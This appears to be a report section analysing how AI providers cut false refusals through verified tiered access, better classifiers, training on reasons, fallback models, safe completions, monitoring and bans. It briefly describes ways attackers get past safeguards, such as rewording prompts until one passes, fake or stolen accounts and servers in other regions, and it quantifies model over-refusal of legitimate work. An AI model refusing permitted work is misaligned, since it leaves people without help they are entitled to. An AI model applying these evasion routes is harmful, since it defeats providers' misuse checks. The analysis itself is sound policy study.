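A refused user who can't easily switch to another model may still get an answer by proving who they are. Under tiered access, approved users get looser safeguards or stronger models than the public. The provider no longer needs one threshold for everyone, so a security tester can get an answer that an intruder using the same words can't. But people who don't qualify still face the refusals, and the provider may become stricter with them once most other legitimate users have been approved.

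### Why proof can work where words fail

An attacker can type "I'm on the blue team" as easily as a defender can. Proof of identity is more informative if providing it burdens attackers more than legitimate users. Suppose that approved access is worth b a year to someone, and that the burden of getting approved, counting effort, money and lost privacy, is c. They will apply if b is greater than c. The check separates the two groups if b exceeds c for legitimate users but not for attackers, which economists call a separating equilibrium.

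For example, a researcher who loses $400 a year to false refusals will gladly spend $100 worth of time applying for access. An attacker who doesn't want their real name on file might have to pay $2,000 for somebody else's approved account. The check can therefore keep out a petty fraudster who values access at $1,000 but admit a ransomware gang that values it at $50,000.

Attackers also have to consider how long an approved account will last. If each answer is worth $100 to them and the provider closes the account after 50 answers on average, a $2,000 account returns $5,000. If closer monitoring cuts that to 10 answers, the account returns $1,000 and isn't worth buying. Identity checks and account security also reduce the attacker's profit by raising the price of an approved account.

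### The cybersecurity programs

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), the company added two tiers, Blue and Red, in August.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how the company's models handled the same request at different levels of access. The request was for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 either had the chat flagged or offered safer help, such as a check for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

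A second request was to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access offered only defensive checks. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained mainly to refuse less, built the attack and tried it on a local test service. The first request is close to what the shop programmer needed, so trusted access can remove that kind of false refusal. But OpenAI chose these examples, so they don't show how reliably approved users get such answers.

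Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. The table compares both companies' programs as they stood in late 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking repairs |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized break-in testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
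| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized break-in testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized testing of systems such as power grids |

All three of Anthropic's tiers include Mythos, so an approved bug hunter with a paid plan can now use it for defensive work. Anthropic says members of Project Glasswing, an earlier restricted program, move into the top tier without new approval for current models. Anthropic and the US government jointly review all other applicants for that tier.

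Some uses remain off-limits after approval. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request that states a malicious purpose. For users with trusted access to GPT-5.5, OpenAI continued to block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

An individual applying to OpenAI for tiered access must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and pass an identity check. They must also have a hardware security key, a small physical device holding a secret that nobody can copy, and turn on a security setting that disables passwords and ordinary account recovery. Someone who loses all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

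Organizations go through different checks. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires them to attest to background checks, organization-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. They also need evidence of experience, such as, for a testing firm, a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw or a recognized accreditation.

Google Cloud customers can join Anthropic's program by linking their project and agreeing to share data with Anthropic. This covers Claude but not Google's Gemini models.

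Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's guidance on these programs gives the number of applicants or the share rejected. Anthropic does give target times for most decisions. Its target for the lowest tier is two days, down from the seven business days it once allowed for every application, but that is still a long time during a break-in. Hugging Face's AI tools analyzed the intrusion into its systems in hours, so a company in that position would need approval before the break-in.

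### Refusals after approval

Approved users can still face false refusals at both companies. At OpenAI, a separate filter or the model itself may block an approved user's request because the request seems too ambiguous or because another safeguard applies.

Some refusals happen because of settings. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, so an approved user who hasn't switched it on gets the ordinary safeguards. At Anthropic, an organization using the Claude Console that exceeds its tier's user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Every administrator counts toward that limit.

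The choice of model matters more. According to OpenAI, Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. In May, trusted access covered GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's most capable model. By the end of November, an individual with Blue approval had to choose between fewer refusals on an older model and ordinary safeguards on the newest one.

OpenAI said it was working to extend reduced refusals on the first GPT-6 Astra to Blue users. It has since done so for those whose organization also has Red approval. Individuals can't apply for Red, so the change mainly helped people whose employers had already passed the stricter review.

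### Narrower access in biology

Biologists have fewer ways to get approval. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and their intended use. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

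Anthropic is setting up a Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. In August, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company had enrolled its first participants, but most researchers in biology and chemistry could still use only its Opus models because Fable blocked professional biology. In September, Anthropic expected to open enrollment to scientists soon. In *Claude Mythos access*, it invites people whose organizations may be eligible to sign up for notifications. Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't help these researchers, since it leaves the biology safeguards unchanged.

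This caution may be justified even if most applicants are honest. Suppose a verification program saves legitimate users $9 million a year. If an abused account could do at most $1 million of damage, the program is worthwhile as long as it admits fewer than nine of them a year. If an abused account could contribute to a $100 billion catastrophe, the program is worthwhile only if it raises the yearly chance of one by less than about 1 in 11,000. A provider could reasonably accept the first risk and still want to know a great deal about each applicant before accepting the second.

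### An example with 100,000 users

The $9 million comes from an example in which 100,000 legitimate users each lose between $0 and $400 a year to false refusals, spread evenly over that range. The average loss is $200 and the total is $20 million. The provider then offers verification, which ends false refusals for users who complete it but costs each of them $100 a year in time, money and privacy. Twenty percent of users can't qualify, and their losses are spread over the same range as everyone else's.

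1. Of the 80,000 who can qualify, 60,000 lose more than $100 a year. They verify, at a total cost of $6 million.
2. The other 20,000 who can qualify lose less than $100 each, so verifying isn't worth it. They go on losing $50 on average, or $1 million in all.
3. The 20,000 who can't qualify go on losing $200 on average, or $4 million in all.

The total therefore falls by $9 million, to $11 million. Nobody is worse off, and the largest gains go to people who were losing the most.

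Now suppose the provider makes the safeguards twice as strict for unverified users, so each of them loses twice as much. Verifying then becomes worthwhile for another 10,000 people.

| Situation | People who verify | Others who could qualify | People who can't qualify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | – | $16 million | $4 million | $20 million |
| Verification, same safeguards | $6 million | $1 million | $4 million | $11 million |
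| Verification, twice as strict for the unverified | $7 million | $0.5 million | $8 million | $15.5 million |

Verification has lowered the total cost but moved part of it onto the fifth of users it excludes, who now bear more than half of the total and twice as much as they did originally. If the provider made the safeguards a little over three times as strict, the total would return to $20 million, with the excluded users bearing about $12 million of it.

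Doubling the strictness adds $4.5 million to legitimate users' losses, and $4 million of that falls on people who can't qualify for verification. Those who can qualify lose only another $0.5 million, because most can get verified for $100. A provider that hears mainly from its verified customers will therefore notice little of the harm. The extra strictness could be worthwhile only if it prevents more than $4.5 million of misuse.

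The result also depends on three of the assumptions:

- **How much approval helps.** If it removes only half of a user's loss, the total falls from $20 million to $18 million instead of $11 million. Verification is then worthwhile only for people losing more than $200, and they keep half of their losses. The gap between older and newer models at OpenAI could have this effect.
- **What it costs.** If the cost is $200 instead of $100, the total is $16 million.
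- **Who can't qualify.** If the excluded fifth are the people with the largest losses, the total is about $14 million. If they are the people with the smallest losses, it is about $9 million.

### Who can't qualify

The programs' rules suggest that they exclude some users more than others. Penetration testing and exploit development are most likely to trigger a block, but neither company lets individuals apply for the tiers that cover them. An independent tester can get approval for defensive work and still face refusals in the main part of the job.

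Starting a firm doesn't necessarily solve this. According to Anthropic, a small testing firm without accreditation or similar proof needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, recent evidence of client work and two testers with professional certificates. A qualified tester who has just started working alone would not meet those conditions. These requirements make it harder for an attacker to pose as a firm, but they also favor businesses that were already established when they needed the model.

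The shop programmer's access depends on who owns the shop. Someone who maintains their employer's site could check the repair using Anthropic's Defense Access, obtained through the employer. A freelancer who maintains it for a client would need separate approval for external work. That approval covers one service at a time and requires the name of a company officer. OpenAI's rules are looser here, since they allow users to test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization.

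Students have a similar difficulty. A university can apply to Anthropic as an organization, but a student teaching themselves to test networks has no client, employer or track record to cite. OpenAI's minimum age also excludes younger students. In biology, access through a supervisor might help. Anthropic's support plan for scientists lets the verified head of a laboratory add its other researchers, though the plan doesn't loosen the safeguards. A student whose supervisor hadn't applied would still have no such access.

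People without a physical photo ID or a phone with a camera may be unable to complete Anthropic's check for individuals, however legitimate their work is. OpenAI doesn't accept every hardware key, and its more secure sign-in setting isn't available on accounts managed by a large organization, so employees with those accounts have to rely on their employer's application.

An applicant's location can matter as much as its conduct. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers an organization's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A hospital's security team could face stricter requirements because of what its government might demand.

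Verifying identity is different from judging people by nationality, as the June export order did. Better identity checks might have let Anthropic keep US users online during the suspension, but foreign users, including foreign-born researchers at American universities, would still have lost access.

OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organizations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidized access. This helps people who could qualify but can't afford access, but it doesn't help those who lack the required documents or live in an ineligible location.

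### What users give up in privacy

A user who verifies gives the provider both an ID and a record of their conversations. Anthropic uses the data it retains from participants to monitor for misuse, and by default a person may review what its automated checks flag. A security researcher's stored conversations may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so a breach at the provider could expose both those flaws and the researcher's identity.

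Large organizations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations store retained data in cloud systems they control. Individual researchers have no comparable option. OpenAI handles retention separately from Daybreak, so approval for Daybreak doesn't by itself entitle anyone to have their data deleted.

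Verification is also awkward for people who work under a pseudonym. Anthropic advises that the name on an applicant's evidence should match the person it is verifying. A bug hunter who publishes only under an online handle may have excellent evidence, but not in their own name. Telling Anthropic that the handle is theirs would probably speed up the application, but it would end the separation the handle was meant to preserve.

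In the example, the $100 includes these losses. People value privacy very differently, and someone who would pay $400 to avoid sending a company their passport will not verify even to end the largest loss. Counting only the people the provider rejects would miss those who choose not to verify.

### Stolen, sold and misused accounts

A verified account is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one. Anthropic anticipated this in May 2025, when it was exempting some manually vetted users from its new classifiers. It hired outside firms to monitor black markets and other forums for jailbreaks and leaked credentials.

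Hardware keys defend well against account theft, because an attacker who tricks a researcher into revealing a password still can't sign in without the device. But the researcher can sell the account along with the key. An identity check discourages this because the seller's name stays attached to whatever the buyer does, though it gives little protection if the seller used a false identity.

Neither measure stops an approved employee from misusing their own access. Anthropic relies more on background checks, limits on the number of users and monitoring to address that risk. Each of these burdens legitimate users. A limit of 75 users may be too low for a large team, and monitoring causes much of the privacy loss.

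Users can get past weaker controls by giving false details. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a researcher who reached Claude from an unsupported region through US-based virtual servers, using an automatically generated account. The researchers also hid the purpose of their work. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists. Nothing indicates that any of these people had passed an identity check, so the case is evidence against trusting a user's apparent location, not against verification. It does raise a problem for verifying organizations, because a legitimate platform can have illegitimate users.

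Verification systems can also make mistakes. OpenAI corrected a technical problem in its process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and apologized. It told those users to reapply under the current requirements but did not guarantee approval. OpenAI's explanation does not make clear whether the error had admitted people who should have failed verification, but some legitimate users probably lost access through no fault of their own.

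### Does staying unverified become suspicious?

The threshold rule gives a provider a reason to become stricter with unverified users. The earlier case had a million requests, 100 of them malicious, with d = 3 and H = 10,000L. If 70% of legitimate users verify, no attacker gets approved, and everyone sends the same number of requests, then the unverified group sends about 300,000 legitimate requests and all 100 malicious ones. The base rate in that group is about 1 in 3,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 across all requests.

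The best false-positive rate for unverified users then rises from 6.7% to 13.6%. The doubling assumed in the example, where 70% of users also end up verifying, was therefore not extreme. Total false refusals fall from about 66,800 to 40,800, and missed attacks fall from 6.7 to 2.9. By the rule, the provider has improved on both kinds of error. But unverified users are refused about twice as often as before, even though their behavior hasn't changed.

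By the same calculation, a provider should keep some safeguards for approved users. Suppose that 5 of the 100 malicious requests come from verified accounts, among 700,000 legitimate ones. The best false-positive rate for that group is about 0.9%, far below 6.7%. Removing the filter entirely would lead to misuse losses of 50,000L, while the best filter reduces the combined loss to about 19,400L.

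In this example, 2,999 of every 3,000 unverified requests are still legitimate. A provider can therefore have good statistical grounds for a stricter threshold even though it has very little reason to suspect any particular unverified user. This matters if employers, websites or governments start to treat verification as a sign of good character. Someone may be unverified because they value privacy, rarely need the restricted help, or live where the program isn't available.

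So far, providers don't appear to have simply tightened the public tier as verification expanded. Anthropic loosened its public cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1 and opened its three tiers the following month. Applicants it rejects can still use the public models. OpenAI's record is less clear. Its newer models have stricter safeguards for the public, but they are also more capable, which would justify some tightening even without a verification program.

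### The case for verification and its critics

The best argument for verification is that it adds information no classifier can extract from a request. Wybitul makes this case for dual-use requests generally. OpenAI similarly argues that wider access depends on greater confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether they are authorized. It expects to broaden access as its methods for establishing this improve.

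An identity check alone answers only the first of OpenAI's three questions. A licensed tester can attack a system without permission, and a verified defender can make a request that looks exactly like an attack. Anthropic asks organizations with in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. That confirmation is closer to what a provider needs to know, but the provider mostly has to take the organization's word for it.

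Moussouris's objection that Fable's safeguards interrupt routine defensive work also applies here. Anthropic says users don't need verification for everyday secure development, but its safety margin has caught some of that work. A programmer who is blocked once a month may not apply for verification, either because they don't think of themselves as a security professional or because the application isn't worth the trouble. Verification does little for people with small, occasional losses, even if there are many such people.

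Another objection is that skilled attackers can avoid the check by using an open-weight model, so only honest users give up time and privacy. The check may still deter the opportunistic attackers in Commey's model. But where a substitute is easy to get, removing the block would help more people than asking for ID. The case for verification is strongest where a model gives attackers help they can't find elsewhere and specialists need the same help.

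Verification also gives providers a lot of discretion over who can do certain kinds of work. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. Fully explaining the checks could teach an attacker how to pass, but secrecy leaves an honest applicant unable to correct a mistake. Neither company's guidance for applicants mentions an independent reviewer, who could examine the decision without publishing the checks.

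Providers could settle part of this dispute with figures they presumably already have. The share of applicants they reject, by country and type of applicant, would replace the 20% in the example with a real number. False-positive rates for verified and unverified users, measured on similar requests before and after a program expands, would indicate whether expanding access for some users led to more mistaken refusals for those excluded.

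## Lowering false refusals for everyone without checking identity

Verification doesn't help people who can't or don't want to prove who they are. To help them, a provider has to change the safeguards that apply to everyone. It can make its classifiers more accurate, train its models to refuse more precisely, give limited answers instead of refusing, or let more requests through and act against attackers afterwards.

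### A more accurate classifier

Anthropic tried the first of these in its August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology safeguards. The launch classifier blocked almost all biology, so it mostly had to recognize the topic. Recognizing danger within the topic is much harder. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Questions about that work could look like questions about making a poison.

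Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, with advice from internal and external experts. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by 85%, as mentioned earlier, though dual-use professional work stayed blocked. The update took effect in Anthropic's own products on August 6, after Fable 5 had been publicly available with the broader block for about 39 days. It reached other companies' cloud platforms later.

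Anthropic described the 85% in August as a fall in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September as a fall in false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions. The September description covers fewer requests and gives less information about what researchers gained.

Anthropic published no miss rate for either the old or the new classifier, saying only that the new one "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. Suppose the old classifier blocked 90% of benign biology requests and the new one blocks 13.5%, which is 85% fewer. Under the normal curves used earlier, with d = 3, Anthropic could have achieved this just by raising the threshold, but the miss rate would have risen from about 1 in 100,000 to 2.9%. Keeping the old miss rate with the new block rate would have required a d of about 5.4. A classifier with either miss rate would "generally trigger"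 on harmful requests, but the difference matters a great deal if a single miss could contribute to a catastrophe.

The retraining probably did improve the separation, because the new rules drew distinctions that the launch classifier didn't make. But a provider doesn't have to use every improvement to reduce false refusals. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable, which offset some of the reduction in false refusals that a better classifier could have allowed. The two-stage cascades described earlier help indirectly, by making it practical to check suspicious requests with a more accurate classifier.

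### Training on the reason without the refusal

A better classifier can't prevent refusals by the model itself, which made up about 38% of Opus 5's false refusals in Jordan's tests. Safety training usually pairs each harmful request with a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim, September 2026) removed the stock refusal and kept the reason.

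They took four small open-weight models that had not been trained as assistants and trained each one on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. They then measured how often each model answered XSTest's safe questions and the harmful requests in AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. They counted partial or overly cautious replies to the safe questions as refusals. The table shows two of the models.

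| Model | Safety answers in training | Safe questions answered | AdvBench answered | MaliciousInstruct answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal and reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reason naming the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal and reason | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Reason only | 75% | 4% | 6% |
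| Mistral 7B | Reason naming the requested act | 83% | 6% | 8% |

Removing the stock refusal from the training data cut Llama's false refusals from 61% to 29%. Some of the improvement came from refusing less in general, especially for Mistral. If the XSTest and AdvBench results followed normal curves, d would rise from about 1.8 to 2.6 for Llama, but only from 2.3 to 2.4 for Mistral. The results were better on four other sets of harmful requests, many of them written as jailbreaks. Llama answered 20% of these after training on reasons alone, compared with 21% when the training included refusals, and Mistral answered 15% compared with 16%.

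The stock phrase seems to teach a model to react to individual words. Kim and Kim put the refusal back only where a training request contained the word "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, down from 88%, while its answer rate for questions containing "drug", "kill" or "steal" hardly changed. (The answer rate for questions about money fell whichever word they chose.) Even a friendly stock phrase, "Thank you for asking!", at the start of every safety answer cut the share of safe XSTest questions that Llama answered from 71% to 44%.

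It isn't clear how much this would help users of commercial models. Companies train on far more data, and the latest models in Jordan's tests already refused less than 3% of XSTest prompts. They still refused 15% to 45% of FalseReject prompts, so a trial on those harder prompts would be more informative. Any gain wouldn't depend on the number of attackers, since these refusals come from the model's training.

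### Falling back to a weaker model

A provider can also make each block less disruptive, as Anthropic does by passing blocked requests to an Opus model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, which may trigger the same block because the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a user can lose access to Fable because of text they didn't write. Developers using the API get no fallback unless they set it up.

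On short questions, fallback can recover most of the loss. The Batch's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes a test by the evaluation company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.2% with fallback and 55.6% when each refusal counted as a failure. Even with fallback, the loss may be larger on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 took over, though the two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty.

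Fallback gives attackers little advantage, since anyone can send the same request to Opus directly. But paddo quotes Anthropic's finding that the fallback models answer some requests the stronger model would have refused.

Reducing the harm each block does to legitimate users can also lead a provider to block more. In the earlier example, with d = 3 and 1 malicious request in 10,000, suppose that falling back to a weaker model saves 80% of the value of a lost answer. L falls to a fifth of its original value, while H stays the same. The best false-positive rate then rises from 6.7% to about 17%. Legitimate users' total loss still falls by half, from about 66,800 to 33,500 times the original L per million requests, and missed attacks fall from 6.7 to 2.1. But a specialist who gets nothing useful from the weaker model now loses an answer two and a half times as often.

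### Safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed the way it trains models to handle doubtful requests, a method it used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to judge the user's intent and then either answer fully or refuse. This made their responses too sensitive to small changes in wording. OpenAI's o3 gave full details for setting off a firework charge from a distance when the question was worded like an engineering problem, but refused when the user asked for the same facts more bluntly.

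With safe completions, the model learns to judge its own answer. During training, each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for safety, s, and another for helpfulness, h. The reward is

r = h × s

For example, a complete but dangerous answer might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation without the dangerous details might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give this kind of answer. Offering a useful alternative also counts as helpful. In the small game by Mattsson and colleagues, revealing only some facts helped the defender, which is a theoretical reason to think partial answers can work.

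Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained version that differed only in its safety training. Human reviewers compared both models' answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behavior, some of them benign. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. Mistakes also tended to be less serious with safe completion. Among unsafe answers to biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though those two models differ in many other ways.

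Legitimate users may have gained less than these figures suggest. In the same controlled comparison, an AI judge also scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, counting only safe answers. The gains were small for benign and dual-use prompts but more than one point for malicious ones. A bare refusal scores 1 and safety education scores 2, so much of the gain on malicious prompts could come from more informative refusals. The judge also found slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illicit behavior. The main results don't include a separate false-refusal rate.

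Some users need the withheld detail. GPT-5 answered the engineering version of the firework question by pointing to safety standards and offering a checklist for suppliers, but gave no numbers. A licensed display operator would have got more from o3. Similarly, the shop programmer might get advice on testing a repair but not the test program itself.

Some later work improves the wording of refusals without changing how many there are. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is designed to leave a model's refusal boundary unchanged while steering the response toward explanations and constructive alternatives. This may save users some time, but they still don't get what they asked for.

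### Catching attackers after the request

A provider can accept more misses if it stops attackers before they do much harm. Suppose monitoring prevents half the harm from each missed request. In the example above, without fallback, H halves and the best false-positive rate falls from 6.7% to 4.2%. More malicious requests get through, about 10 per million instead of 6.7, but their total harm falls by almost a quarter. This works only if the harm takes time or many requests, because banning an attacker doesn't help once they have a complete set of instructions.

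Monitoring can also detect patterns that no single request reveals. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same prompt, hundreds of times if necessary, until one version gets through. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

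Bans shift some of the cost back to attackers by making them replace their accounts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average. If the provider bans each account after 20 attempts, the attacker needs about five accounts, which cost $10 at $2 each or $1,000 at $200 each. Some attackers may pay closer to the lower price. Anthropic says that distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities, often involves thousands of fake accounts. Other attackers use credentials stolen from legitimate business customers, who may then lose access when the provider reacts.

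Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, which it says disrupts coordinated attacks. The charge applies to requests about biology, distillation and frontier AI development that are blocked before any answer. Falsely flagged users pay it too, though Anthropic says its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories. At Fable 5's ordinary input price of $10 per million tokens, an attacker who made 400 attempts of 1,000 tokens each would pay $4. A scientist who submitted 100,000 tokens of research papers would pay $1 for a single mistaken block, plus the price of the Opus answer. Because the charge depends on length, it does little to deter attackers who can use short prompts.

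#### Bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals. The table combines figures from its *Platform Security* (2025), the January edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and the July edition.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
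| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The number of bans in the first half of 2026 was therefore about 16 times as high.

These totals also include bans for breaking Anthropic's terms of service or creating an account in an unsupported location, and one attacker may have many accounts, so the totals don't measure how many attackers Anthropic stopped. The 42,000 reversals are 0.37% of bans in that period, but some wrongly banned people probably never appealed. If Anthropic was wrong about unappealed bans as often as it reversed appealed ones, it would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. That estimate is probably too high, because people who run fake accounts have less reason to appeal.

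A wrongful ban can harm a user much more than a false refusal. If each of the 42,000 reinstated users lost ten days of access and would have sent 20 requests a day, together they lost 8.4 million answers. Anthropic lets users banned for usage-policy violations export their data, but they can't continue their work on the service while banned. A provider that loosened its filter and banned more people could therefore report fewer false refusals while wrongful bans left some legitimate users much worse off.

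#### Data retention

Monitoring across conversations requires storing them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days. The change affected organizations with zero data retention agreements, but not individual subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. By default, no employee can read the stored data, and every human review leaves a permanent record. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Anthropic said the data would also help it find and reduce false positives, so users who were wrongly refused could eventually benefit.

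Some organizations couldn't accept the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to evaluate Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. If an organization can't use a model for this reason, the effect is the same as if the model refused all its requests, but no count of false refusals would include it.

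Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular but considered it essential. In August, OpenAI began testing an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which sends the company a narrow safety signal without revealing prompts or answers. It doesn't cover OpenAI's consumer plans. Anthropic then announced a system that lets eligible businesses keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage and review flagged activity themselves. These businesses give up less privacy, but they have to pay their cloud provider for the storage and supply staff for the reviews.

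CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pressure from business customers. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default minimum retention period for Fable 5.2 in November, with temporary exemptions for eligible customers.

### Which approaches improve the trade-off

The table compares the approaches with a plain refusal at the same level of attack.

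| Approach | False refusals | Missed attacks | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate classifier | Fewer | No more, if the accuracy gain is real | Development time, during which users wait |
| Training on reasons | Fewer in small models | Slightly more on some tests | Retraining |
| Fallback | As many or more, but each costs less | Few extra | Weaker answers |
| Safe completions | Fewer outright refusals, more partial answers | Similar or fewer | Missing details |
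| Monitoring and bans | Fewer only if the provider loosens its filter | More at first, with some harm prevented later | Privacy, storage and wrongful bans |

The case is strongest for better distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones, because this can reduce both false refusals and harmful answers. Training on reasons seems to have a similar effect in some small models, but the evidence that it would help large ones is weaker.

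Safe completions improve the trade-off when a useful answer doesn't need the dangerous details. When it does, as with the programmer's test exploit, the user is still refused, only more politely. Fallback mostly gives users a weaker answer instead of none, which helps most users but not those whose work needs the stronger model.

Monitoring and bans could let a provider refuse fewer legitimate requests, but only if it also relaxes its real-time filter. Anthropic introduced the retention rule on the same day as Fable 5's unusually strict classifiers, so business customers initially had to accept both.
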